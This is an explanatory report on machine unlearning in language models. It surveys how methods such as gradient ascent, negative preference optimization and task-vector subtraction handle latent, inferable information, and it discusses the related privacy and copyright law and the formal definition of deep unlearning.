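# Can a trained AI model be made to forget what it could infer? Approximate unlearning and latent information

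## What unlearning removes and what latent information is

Machine unlearning is a family of methods meant to remove chosen information, or its influence, from a trained machine-learning model. The idea grew out of data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. Many researchers think this right also covers models trained on the data, though this is still disputed. Since the arrival of large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, people have looked to unlearning for other purposes, such as removing copyrighted passages or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 810 papers on the subject on one preprint server by early December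 2024, more than half of them from that year.

Unlearning methods first targeted information stated in a model's training data. But a trained model can also produce information that no training document states, because it follows from several documents together or from a pattern across thousands of them. It is much less clear whether unlearning can remove this unstated information. That depends first on what the methods do to a model.

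### Why a model is not a database

A database keeps each record in a known place, so an administrator can find the row with a phone number, delete it and check that it has gone. A language model consists of weights (or parameters), often billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. Each training example changes a great many weights, and many other examples change the same weights. Nobody can yet tell which part of the weights came from a given document, so, as Bogen and colleagues point out, there is no clean way to find and delete a training example.

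In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data policy non-profit, brought four academic researchers together with data protection regulators to discuss the problem. In *Technologist Roundtable*, the FPF's summary of the meeting, Gray and Smith (2025) report the experts' view that information in a model is "tangled up", so removing dangerous knowledge about bioweapons may lower a system's performance on science in general, or even on essay writing. A model's weights can also contain information that its answers don't show. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on facts that a model could no longer give in answer to any test question. Under one training method, these facts still kept about 69% of the rise in likelihood that the original training had produced.

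A developer can at least search the training set before training starts, but this is hard. People write an address in many different ways, for example, and a search has to catch each of them. The FPF's experts thought it possible to train a classifier that finds every passage of the first Harry Potter book in a training set, but less feasible to do so for every copyrighted book.

Even when a model keeps its facts in an external database, deleting a record does not show that the model can no longer produce the fact. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models that look up facts in such a database when answering. The audit deletes a fact, then asks the model about it with lookup off and again with lookup on. A correct answer with lookup off suggests that the weights held the fact all along. With lookup on, the answer may also come from an alias or a related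 entry that nobody deleted.

### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and output suppression

Let $D$ be the training data, $D_F$ the forget set (the examples to forget) and $D_R$ the retain set (in the formal definition, everything else). Let $A$ be the training procedure, which is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. Exact unlearning means retraining, in whole or in part, without the unwanted data. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, it requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as $A(D_R)$, the weights from retraining on the retained data, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

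The best-known way to avoid retraining the whole model, SISA, splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains a model on each and pools their predictions. To delete an example, only the model that trained on the relevant part needs retraining, which cuts the computation to roughly $1/N$. The great merit of such schemes, according to Liu (2024) in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, is that "the algorithm is the proof": the other models never trained on the deleted example, so nobody has to test whether they forgot it. The drawback is that large models get much of their strength from learning on all the data together. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) judges even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, which rules it out for any model that already exists, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025)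 observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model's weights so that it resembles a model retrained without the data. In the strictest version, a theorem bounds how far the two models can differ, usually with two small numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy. Many of these theorems need assumptions that large neural networks do not meet. The methods commonly used for language models have no such bound, so their results have to be tested. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) names verification as a key challenge for the field.

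Output suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely or blocks them, but does not guarantee that the information has been removed from the model. A filter may check each answer before the user sees it, or the developer may add hidden instructions to every prompt. Some developers also train the model further so that it declines to answer. Gray and Smith report that in mid-2025 developers were not routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and most relied on suppression filters.

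Authors use these labels differently, and readers who don't notice this will misread claims of success. Gray and Smith use "approximate unlearning" to mean adjusting a model's weights to remove information. Bogen and colleagues reserve their corresponding term, "inexact unlearning", for methods with a proof that the edited model is close to a retrained one. Nearly all those methods apply to older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, so Bogen and colleagues class most weight changes made to generative models as output suppression, along with filters. They suggest that such changes are more like alignment, the further training that steers a model towards wanted behaviour, than unlearning. *SoK* (2026) instead classes everything short of exact unlearning as approximate and subdivides it by the strength of the guarantee, including methods with none.

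The disagreement is more about terminology than facts. A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, who co-wrote the Bogen paper, were among the four researchers at the FPF's meeting. The FPF summary also blurs the boundary, because it classifies fine-tuning a model not to output something as suppression, although fine-tuning changes the weights too.

This report names methods by their aim. Editing a model's weights to imitate retraining is approximate unlearning, and training a model to refuse is output suppression. An edit meant to imitate retraining may still turn out only to suppress outputs, and Xu and colleagues likewise hold that a change in parameters does not by itself establish removal.

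### Observed and latent information

Bogen and colleagues define observed information as data "explicitly presented to the model during training". This can be a set of documents, a whole document or a single phone number within a document. Latent information is information that is not stated in the training data "but that can be derived or otherwise elicited from a trained model".

Gray and Smith give an example small enough to follow all the way through. One sentence in a dataset has Lucy going to John's house on Saturday. Another places John's house in Washington, DC. Both are observed information. That Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday is latent: no sentence contains it, but anyone who has read the two can work it out. The two sentences are its supporting facts, meaning facts that, with others, allow someone to infer the target. (A target is whatever fact, concept or ability a request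 wants forgotten.)

Latent information can be false. Bogen and colleagues use a similar case, in which Carlos is due at a party at Susan's house in Philadelphia. This suggests that he will be in Philadelphia, but they note that he may attend by video call. A person may still want a false inference about them removed.

Suppose Lucy now asks a developer to make a model forget that she will be in Washington. The developer searches the training data for documents that state this and finds none. The forget set is empty and the retain set is the whole dataset, so retraining yields a model with the same distribution as the original. This satisfies the definition of exact unlearning, but the model can still conclude that Lucy will be in Washington, because exact unlearning only removes the influence of documents in the forget set.

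A more helpful developer would look for supporting facts to delete. Removing either every mention of Lucy's visit or John's address would prevent the inference, but removing the address would also delete a fact about John that nobody asked to remove. Lucy's request does not determine which of the two to delete. In a real dataset, the visit might also appear in a calendar entry or a thank-you note, and John's address in many other places.

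The scope problem is the difficulty of identifying and reaching everything that must be removed for a target to be forgotten, including whatever implies it. Gray and Smith state that retraining can remove only data that are in the dataset and guarantees nothing about the latent information left in the model. A model trained entirely on non-copyrighted images, for example, may still draw copyrighted characters. Gray and Smith are more cautious about approximate and suppression methods, describing only an intention when they write that these "may aim to address" problems of scope. Elsewhere in the same document, they note that unlearning methods often struggle to remove latent information.

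A year earlier, Liu had described the difficulty as one of entailment. A request usually includes a few examples of what to forget, but the same information appears elsewhere in many forms and has many consequences, so forgetting only those examples, even exactly, would not be enough. He uses the fact that Joe Biden was president of the United States as an example, and asks whether forgetting Biden would also require forgetting the colour of his cat. Xu and colleagues add that a fact or ability someone asks a model to forget may not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data, and that a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that contributed to the fact or ability.

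### Sorting the targets, and the places where inference happens

Latent information includes many kinds of knowledge, and an argument that holds for Lucy's whereabouts may fail for the knowledge of how to make a toxin. Bogen and colleagues describe a spectrum from simple deductions to what they call higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman", toxicity or mathematical reasoning, and they decline to divide it. This report divides it into the categories below only to keep different arguments separate. They are not an established classification.

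It distinguishes three kinds of target. One is a fact that can be deduced from a few others, as with Lucy. Removing one of those supporting facts may be enough to block the deduction, provided the target can't be deduced another way. Deep unlearning therefore tries to remove the target along with enough supporting facts that nobody can deduce it from what remains.

Other targets are values inferred from many observations. For example, someone may never name her home town but write several hundred posts about late buses, closed shops and local weather that together fit only one place. No single post implies the town. Deleting fifty of them may leave the town just as easy to infer, and a developer has no natural point at which to say that the supporting facts are gone.

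The remaining targets are general concepts and abilities. A model's ability to draw something like Spiderman, or to plan a chemical synthesis, relies on material that also serves many other purposes, rather than following from a list of premises as a conclusion does. Some researchers hope to find and erase such concepts in the model's internal representations instead of working on its training documents.

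A model may make an inference during training or only when it answers a question, and this difference matters as much as the target. If it makes the inference during training, its weights come to encode the conclusion itself. Asked where Lucy will be, the model would then answer "Washington" as directly as if a document had said so. If it makes the inference only when it answers, its weights encode the facts about the visit and the address, and the model combines them to produce the answer. Researchers usually test for this second kind of inference with multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining two or more facts. Both kinds count as out-of-context inference because all the evidence comes from training and none of it is in the prompt.

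An inference can also draw on material in the prompt. A user might type in John's address and rely on the model for Lucy's plans. Bogen and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a developer deletes everything covered by a person's deletion request and retrains the model without any of that person's data. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with patterns learned from similar people to make a sensitive and perhaps accurate guess about the person's health.

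The same target may arise in more than one of these places, even in a single model, and each place needs a different remedy. If training has already encoded the conclusion, an edit can act on it directly. If the model infers the conclusion while answering, the weights may contain nothing that corresponds to it, and an edit would have to remove a supporting fact or weaken the model's ability to combine facts. If the user supplies a missing premise, removing that premise from the weights achieves nothing.

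### The basic ways of editing weights

Most approximate unlearning of language models is a form of fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small dataset. The methods differ mainly in which quantity this training raises or lowers. Below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.

**Gradient ascent** lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set by minimising

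$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the model's prediction error on the examples to be forgotten, whereas ordinary training reduces that error. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied it to chosen sequences of text and reported that larger models forgot them with little or no loss of general performance. The paper also claims a stronger empirical privacy guarantee than earlier methods, but this claim applies to cases where the developer knows in advance which data are at risk.

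The method destroys the model if it is left running. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method can always push it lower. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that each step keeps moving the weights by about as much as the last, even after the model has stopped giving an answer. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

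**The retain-set loss** is the usual remedy. It adds ordinary training on examples worth keeping:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The method makes one list of answers less likely while keeping another list likely. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with twenty questions and answers about each, calls this combination gradient difference. It found that methods using a retain set did better than methods without one. The benchmark supplies the retain set, which consists of the authors that the model should still remember. For a real request, somebody has to find suitable examples, which *TOFU* expects to be a challenge.

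**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the original model and $\beta>0$ for a setting that the developer chooses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

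The idea is to push hard on what the model still remembers and to ease off on what it has already forgotten. The gradient shows how. It is the gradient of the ascent method with each example multiplied by a weight

$$W_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models give the answer the same probability, so the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.18 once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the probability falls further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the model's parameters move away from their starting values only logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent.

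When the task was to forget a tenth of the *TOFU* authors, NPO with a retain-set loss was the only method tested that passed the benchmark's forgetting test while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Giving the retain-set loss more weight also improved forgetting up to a point, then made it worse.

*TOFU* compares the edited model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors, and counts forgetting as good when a statistical test shows no significant difference between the two. A perfect score therefore means that the edited model matches a retrained one, including in whatever information retraining leaves behind. The benchmark measures success at removing observed information, so a method could get the top score without affecting what the retained data imply.

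**Task-vector subtraction** takes a detour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first fine-tune a copy of the model to be good at the unwanted task. The difference in weights is the task vector, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original:

$$\tau=\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}-\theta_{\mathrm{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}-\lambda\tau.$$

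If moving a model's weights in one direction teaches a behaviour, moving them in the opposite direction should remove it. Subtracting the weight changes learned for eight image-recognition tasks reduced the largest model's average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the unwanted tasks further, to 3.9%, but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

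Subtracting more of a task vector removes more of the unwanted task but also does more damage to other abilities. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers task vectors from one image model to another. At $\lambda=0.5$, the edit lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tests. At $\lambda=1$, the drops were 35.2 points on the unwanted task and 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond that, the edit stopped being selective and degraded the model as a whole. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proved, in a simplified setting, that subtraction can unlearn one task while sparing others that are irrelevant to it or contradict it. Supporting facts are relevant to their target and consistent with it, so the guarantee doesn't cover a case like Lucy's.

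All of these methods start from a list of examples. Gradient ascent and NPO require the answers that the model should become less likely to give, the retain-set loss requires answers to protect, and a task vector requires a dataset for fine-tuning the model on the unwanted behaviour. For observed information, these examples can in principle be taken from the training data. For latent information, somebody has to make the inference first and then write the examples. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the normal procedure when a request concerns a person, a book or an ability. The developer constructs a set of samples about it and then proceeds as though the request had been for those samples.

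Unlearning a list of examples sometimes also changes outputs that are not on the list. Ilharco and colleagues built one task vector from a collection of toxic comments and subtracted it from GPT-2 Large, an early language model. The share of toxic passages among a thousand newly generated texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. But toxicity is a broad tendency that examples can illustrate, so this result does not show that an edit targeting a single fact will also affect the premises behind it.

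In Lucy's case, the developer could write a question about where she will be on Saturday, with "Washington" as the answer to forget, and run any of these edits on it. The model would become less likely to give that answer. But the sentences about her visit and John's address are not on the forget list, so under the formal definition they belong to the retain set. If the developer samples them for the retain-set loss, the procedure meant to remove Lucy's whereabouts will also train the model to keep the two facts from which they can be inferred.

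## The view that latent information cannot be targeted for removal

To edit the model, the developer in Lucy's case first had to infer the latent fact and then write a list of examples to forget. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an adequate list for most latent information.

### Why removal needs a list

According to this view, a developer can take a document out of the dataset before training, but not out of the weights afterwards. The only guaranteed way to remove information is therefore to take items out of the dataset and train on what is left. A pattern that a model learned across thousands of items was never itself an item in the dataset, so the developer can't take it out.

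Bogen and colleagues accept that deleting some of the items might still weaken the pattern, but nobody can promise that it will, because researchers do not fully understand how latent information arises from observed information. Bogen and colleagues therefore avoid the term "exact unlearning", which readers could take to mean that the method can exactly unlearn anything.

Even if a developer could retrain a model every hour for free, somebody would still have to decide what to leave out of the training data. An algorithm needs a concrete instruction, such as a list of files, and a request to forget "Spiderman" or how to make a toxic molecule does not contain one. Bogen and colleagues see "no obvious or appropriate way" to turn such open-ended aims into tasks for an algorithm.

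This mattered less for older kinds of model. A classifier that labels pictures "dog" or "cat" has the same two possible outputs after unlearning as before. A generative model has an enormous range of possible outputs, so people began to want unlearning to control what a model produces as well as what it learned from. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between these aims and the available methods:

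1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
2. Removing training data may not stop a model from producing something similar.
3. A model is different from the outputs it produces.
4. A model's outputs are different from the uses people make of them.
5. Unlearning can affect information that nobody meant to target.

The difference between suppression and removal matters most when a law specifies one of them. If a statute requires a company to take a record out of its training data, the company probably can't comply by filtering the model's answers, however well the filter works. A filter may be enough if the statute only requires the company to stop showing the record to people.

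### Boundaries that are too narrow or too wide

The opposite error is to assume that removing data will change the outputs. If a developer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains the model, the new model can still produce that number because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like.

It is hard even to say which documents a developer should delete to remove a character like Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted image of him that a search finds would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, from which a model could learn much the same thing. The developer could also remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which might work but would remove far more than the request covered. Bogen and colleagues call the first error under-inclusive and the second over-inclusive, and they see any line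 between them as a difficult and perhaps arbitrary choice.

They give CommonCanvas as a real example of a boundary that was too narrow. Its developers trained this text-to-image model only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse a work. The training set therefore contains no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain personal photographs in which Mickey appears, such as those taken at Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can generate an image that a court might find substantially similar to the character, which is the test for copyright infringement in the United States. Widening the boundary until the model could draw nothing too close to Mickey might mean also removing other cartoon mice and rodents that don't infringe any copyright.

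Dangerous knowledge presents the same problem with higher stakes. A developer can reasonably try to find and delete data that are harmful in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But many dangerous conclusions follow from harmless material. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a model could derive them again if a developer deleted only the formulas. They think deleting the curriculum is probably too broad, because the model would then know no school chemistry.

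These choices also affect how researchers measure success against a retrained model. *TOFU* assigns each question to an invented author in advance, so the comparison model is easy to define. For Spiderman, one comparison model could be trained without the copyrighted images, another could also exclude the Halloween costumes, and others could exclude still more. An edited model might match one of these models but differ from another.

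Output suppression also faces the boundary problem. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so its developer will probably have to train it on pictures of him, and the overall system keeps the information even if the image model has lost it. The filter also needs a threshold for how similar an image must be before it is blocked. Copyright law has no formula for substantial similarity, and it permits some close copies, such as parodies. A technique that blocks images resembling one picture of Mickey Mouse may fail to block images resembling another.

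### Inferring one person's health from other people's data

The boundary problem is worse when the evidence concerns someone other than the person who wants the model to forget. Bogen and colleagues describe such a case, in which a retrained model guesses the health of a person, $p_0$, from similar people's data and a few details in the prompt.

Simple arithmetic shows why removing $p_0$'s data makes so little difference. Suppose the model has in effect learned that 700 out of 1,000 people with a certain background have a certain illness, and $p_0$ is one of the 1,000. If $p_0$ has the illness, retraining without $p_0$ changes the estimate from 70% to 699 out of 999, or 69.97%. If $p_0$ is healthy, the estimate becomes 70.07%. Either way, the user would learn practically the same thing as before.

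A wider boundary would have to include other people's records. Deleting half of the thousand at random would still leave the estimate near 70%, so the developer would have to delete nearly all of them. None of those people asked for their records to be deleted, and a doctor might want the model to know the link between their background and the illness.

The example also shows why a model is different from its outputs. The retrained model contains no data from $p_0$, and it may never mention $p_0$'s health until someone supplies the address and demographic details. The disclosure depends on both the weights and the prompt, but removal acts only on the training data behind the weights. A user can also bring back deleted information by typing it into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues therefore think output suppression may suit this case better.

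Developers can control a model's outputs but not what people do with them. Someone may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and ask a model to explain the difficult steps. Another person may need only the details of a single chemical reaction, which are harmless on their own. To block such answers, developers would have to anticipate what every user already knows and intends. Removing one set of facts might also change a model's answers about other facts that seem unrelated, and developers can't always predict which ones.

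### Abilities built from harmless knowledge

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They distinguish data removal, which concerns identifiable data points, from capability control, which is meant to prevent a model from doing something. They consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning because these involve specific, identifiable data. In the health example, a developer can identify and delete $p_0$'s records, but deleting them does not protect $p_0$ from a guess based on other people's records.

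Barez and colleagues rank knowledge by how hard it is to remove, which depends on how well a developer can trace it to its sources. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. General knowledge is harder because it may come from many examples, although a developer might still trace it. Some knowledge is dangerous only when certain people use it. For example, a detailed account of a software vulnerability helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Abilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning, are the hardest to remove because they can't be traced to particular training examples.

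A model that has lost a specific recipe for a chemical might therefore reconstruct it from the chemistry it retains, or find another route to the same substance. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that rebuilds a method of breaking into computers from basic programming concepts. These examples show what a tester should look for, but Barez and colleagues present them as possibilities and report no experiment of their own that measures how often they happen.

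They also expect developers to redefine the target repeatedly as they discover new ways for a harmful ability to appear. They compare this with reinforcement learning, where designers often have to rewrite a reward after the system finds an unexpected way to earn it. On this view, a developer's first list of targets will nearly always be incomplete, but it can be improved. They add that a model may need the dangerous knowledge to be safe. For example, a model that has forgotten how security vulnerabilities work may be unable to spot and avoid one in the code it writes.

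### What the law requires

If Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models, a company might have to delete an entire model because one person requested erasure. Bogen and colleagues think this would probably stretch the article too far, and targeted removal looks like an attractive compromise.

When Francis, Do and Gray reviewed the debate for the Future of Privacy Forum in autumn 2024, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, European authorities had not settled whether the article applies to models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models store no personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to specific people. David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer, argued that the answer depends on who uses the model and whether they can reasonably identify someone from its output. Under Hamburg's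 approach, an erasure request would cover only the training data. Under Rosenthal's, it would seem to cover latent information too, if a user was likely to elicit it and identify the person.

California has dealt with inferences more directly. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his deputy, Susan Duncan Lee, concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that companies must show consumers the inferences they have made about them, such as "homeowner" or "likely voter", unless an exception applies. An inference counts as personal information if a company draws it from the kinds of information listed in the state's privacy act and uses it to build a profile of the consumer. This holds even when the company drew the inference from public records.

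A consumer's right to see a company's inferences in California may not include a right to have them deleted. The *California Consumer Privacy Act* lets consumers have personal information deleted if a business "has collected [it] from the consumer", and a company's own inference does not obviously fit that description. Bonta and Lee based their conclusion on the broader wording of the right to know, which covers information collected *about* a consumer, and they did not rule on deletion. Bogen and colleagues write that California regulators treat inferences used in a profile as personal information over which consumers can exercise their rights. That is accurate for disclosure but less certain for deletion.

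The rules are stricter for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California has built a website where residents can ask many brokers at once to delete their data. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days, according to the law firm Orrick's *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click Data Deletion*. When a request matches a broker's records, the broker must delete any associated personal information it did not collect directly from the person, including inferences, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*. The state's privacy agency has also enforced its view of inferences in a settlement with the broker Background Alert, its first settlement to involve them. The company had to stop operating as a data broker for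 three years, according to BakerHostetler's *More Scrutiny of California Data Brokers*.

These rules suit an inference that a company has already made and stored. A broker can match a name against its records and delete what it finds. A model that could work out where Lucy will be on Saturday has no such record until someone asks. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that a company can delete a guess about someone's health that its system has saved, but they recommend suppressing the guess if the model is merely able to make it.

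A later California law comes closer to covering that ability. In September 2024 the state amended its definition of personal information to include information in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This could include much latent information, although the law does not define "system", and an earlier draft referred to model weights instead. Francis and colleagues report that, according to a legislative analysis of the bill, a company might comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, fine-tuning the model or changing its parameters directly. If regulators accept these methods, a company could comply without proving that any information has been removed from the model. Francis and colleagues stress that the decision is up to the attorney general and the privacy agency.

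Similarly, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2019 that Google should hide certain search results from people searching within the EU, but did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues think suppression is often what interested parties really want, and they encourage policymakers to ask for reasonable efforts rather than perfect results.

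Some people will still object to a model that holds information about them, even if it never reveals it. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, compare this to a government that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. A citizen can reasonably object that the government should not have the records at all. This objection is convincing for observed information collected without consent. It is harder to apply to the health example, where the model holds no record of $p_0$ and the complaint is about what someone can infer from other people's data.

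### How far the argument reaches

The claim that removal can't target latent information is partly true by definition, because Bogen and colleagues count most edits to a generative model's weights as suppression rather than removal. They also grant that suppression methods apply "to varying degrees of success" to latent information. A weight edit could therefore still leave a model unable to draw Spiderman, although their argument rules out a guarantee that it will. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular edit works.

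They are pessimistic about those experiments too, and expect no significant technical improvement soon, because a model's usefulness and its capacity for harm both come from its ability to generalise. They borrow the computer scientist Ed Felten's phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the mistaken belief that a machine could do everything except one forbidden thing. This is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect control, but it doesn't establish how much harder unlearning would make a harmful task, or how much useful ability it would remove.

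Removing data may do more than the Mickey Mouse example implies. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of its image generator, on a huge collection of web images, many of them sexually explicit. For version 2.0, the company tried to remove the explicit images and trained again from scratch. Aslam and colleagues report that this made such pictures harder to generate, but also made the model worse in some respects that users had not wanted. The company weakened a broad ability by deleting a category of data, even though it had no complete list of what makes an image explicit.

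Bogen and colleagues could accept this result, because they allow that removal may make an output less likely. But the result shows that a vague boundary can be useful. Explicit images are fairly easy to recognise, and they contain most of what a model needs to produce more of them. Harmful chemistry is different because the knowledge behind it is spread through ordinary textbooks.

CommonCanvas is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because its developers selected images by licence and were not trying to remove Mickey Mouse. The photographs from Disney World are observed information, so a developer who wanted to remove Mickey could search for pictures of him, whatever their licence. That search would miss some pictures, and the model might still put together a similar mouse from other cartoons, but CommonCanvas did not test this approach. It shows only that selecting images by copyright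 status fails to exclude a character.

The argument is strongest for open-ended concepts and abilities, where people disagree about what the target includes and the evidence for it serves many other purposes. The health example is different because a developer could in principle list the records of everyone similar to $p_0$, but deleting those records would be unfair to the people they describe and would destroy useful knowledge.

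This view is weakest for simple deductions. Bogen and colleagues' own example, the party at Susan's house in Philadelphia, depends on two sentences that a developer can list. Someone still has to choose which to delete and find every copy of it. But the developer knows both the conclusion and the facts that imply it, so they can at least try to remove enough of those facts to block the conclusion.

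## The view that the facts implying a target can be removed with it

Some researchers start with simple deductions and try to remove a target fact together with the facts that imply it. In October 2024, Wu, Yadav and colleagues formally defined this aim, which they called deep unlearning, in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call unlearning superficial when a method removes the target but leaves facts that imply it.

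### A definition of deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write a fact as two objects with a relation between them. For example, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. The knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of facts that the model knows before unlearning. A set of rules, $\mathcal{R}$, specifies which facts together imply another, as in

$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\wedge(Y,\text{father},Z)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y).$$

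In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. (This rule overlooks stepchildren, so it can produce false conclusions.) The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K},\mathcal{R})$ contains every fact in the knowledge base and everything that anyone can derive from those facts by applying the rules, however many times. If $k$ is the target and $U_k$ is the set of facts that a method removed, the method has deeply unlearned $k$ when

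$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k,\mathcal{R}).$$

Suppose a model has learned the target, that Camila's child is Wyatt, and two other facts: Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. If a developer removes only the target, anyone who gets the other two facts out of the model can deduce it. Removing the target and either one of the other facts is enough to prevent this. Each of these pairs is a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that if the developer put any member of the set back, the target would again be stored in the model or deducible from it.

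The minimal sets grow as the model stores more facts. If it also stores the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the target follows directly from that fact by another rule. Both minimal sets must then include the fact about Wyatt's mother, so each contains three facts.

Wu and colleagues measure success with two numbers. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for whichever minimal set $U^*$ it came closest to removing in full:

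$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U_k\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. Suppose the knowledge base contains ten facts, and a method removes the target and the fact about Wyatt's mother, but also accidentally removes the fact about Camila's job. It has removed two of the three facts in a minimal set, so recall is 0.67. The model still knows six of the seven facts outside the set, so accuracy is 0.86.

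Under the rules, a recall of 0.67 gives no protection. Any removal that blocks every deduction must contain a complete minimal set, which would give a recall of 1, so at any lower recall the target still follows from what the model knows. If a minimal set has ten facts, a recall of 0.8 leaves two of them in place, and an attacker who can extract the model's facts can deduce the target from what remains.

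Computing recall exactly can be very slow, because a target may have very many minimal sets. Wu and colleagues therefore generate a sample of them. Their program finds each group of facts that implies the target and picks one fact at random from each group to remove. It then does the same for every fact it picked, since that fact may follow from others. Finally, it puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half of the facts in their test data, the program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. It can miss some, so the recall it computes may be too low.

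### The same requirement in logic

Logicians had studied a similar problem for decades. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational person should change their beliefs, now known as the AGM model. One of its operations, contraction, removes a belief without adding a new one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, contraction succeeds only if the belief no longer follows from those that remain. Logical truths are exempt because they follow from anything. Deep unlearning imposes the same condition, but considers only what can be inferred with a fixed list of rules rather than with all of logic.

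Hansson's kernel contraction, from 1994, is closer still. It works on a belief base, which contains the beliefs a person holds in their own right but not those that merely follow from them. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted one. To contract, the person gives up at least one belief from every kernel. In *Local Diagnosis*, Wassermann relates this choice to what computer scientists call a hitting set, which shares at least one member with each set in a collection. In the larger version of Camila's case, the three kernels are the target itself, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and the pair of facts about Xavier. The smallest sets that hit all three are the two minimal deep unlearning sets.

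In a belief base, removing the support for a derived belief automatically removes that belief. The same would be true of a language model only if training had not already encoded the derived belief in its weights.

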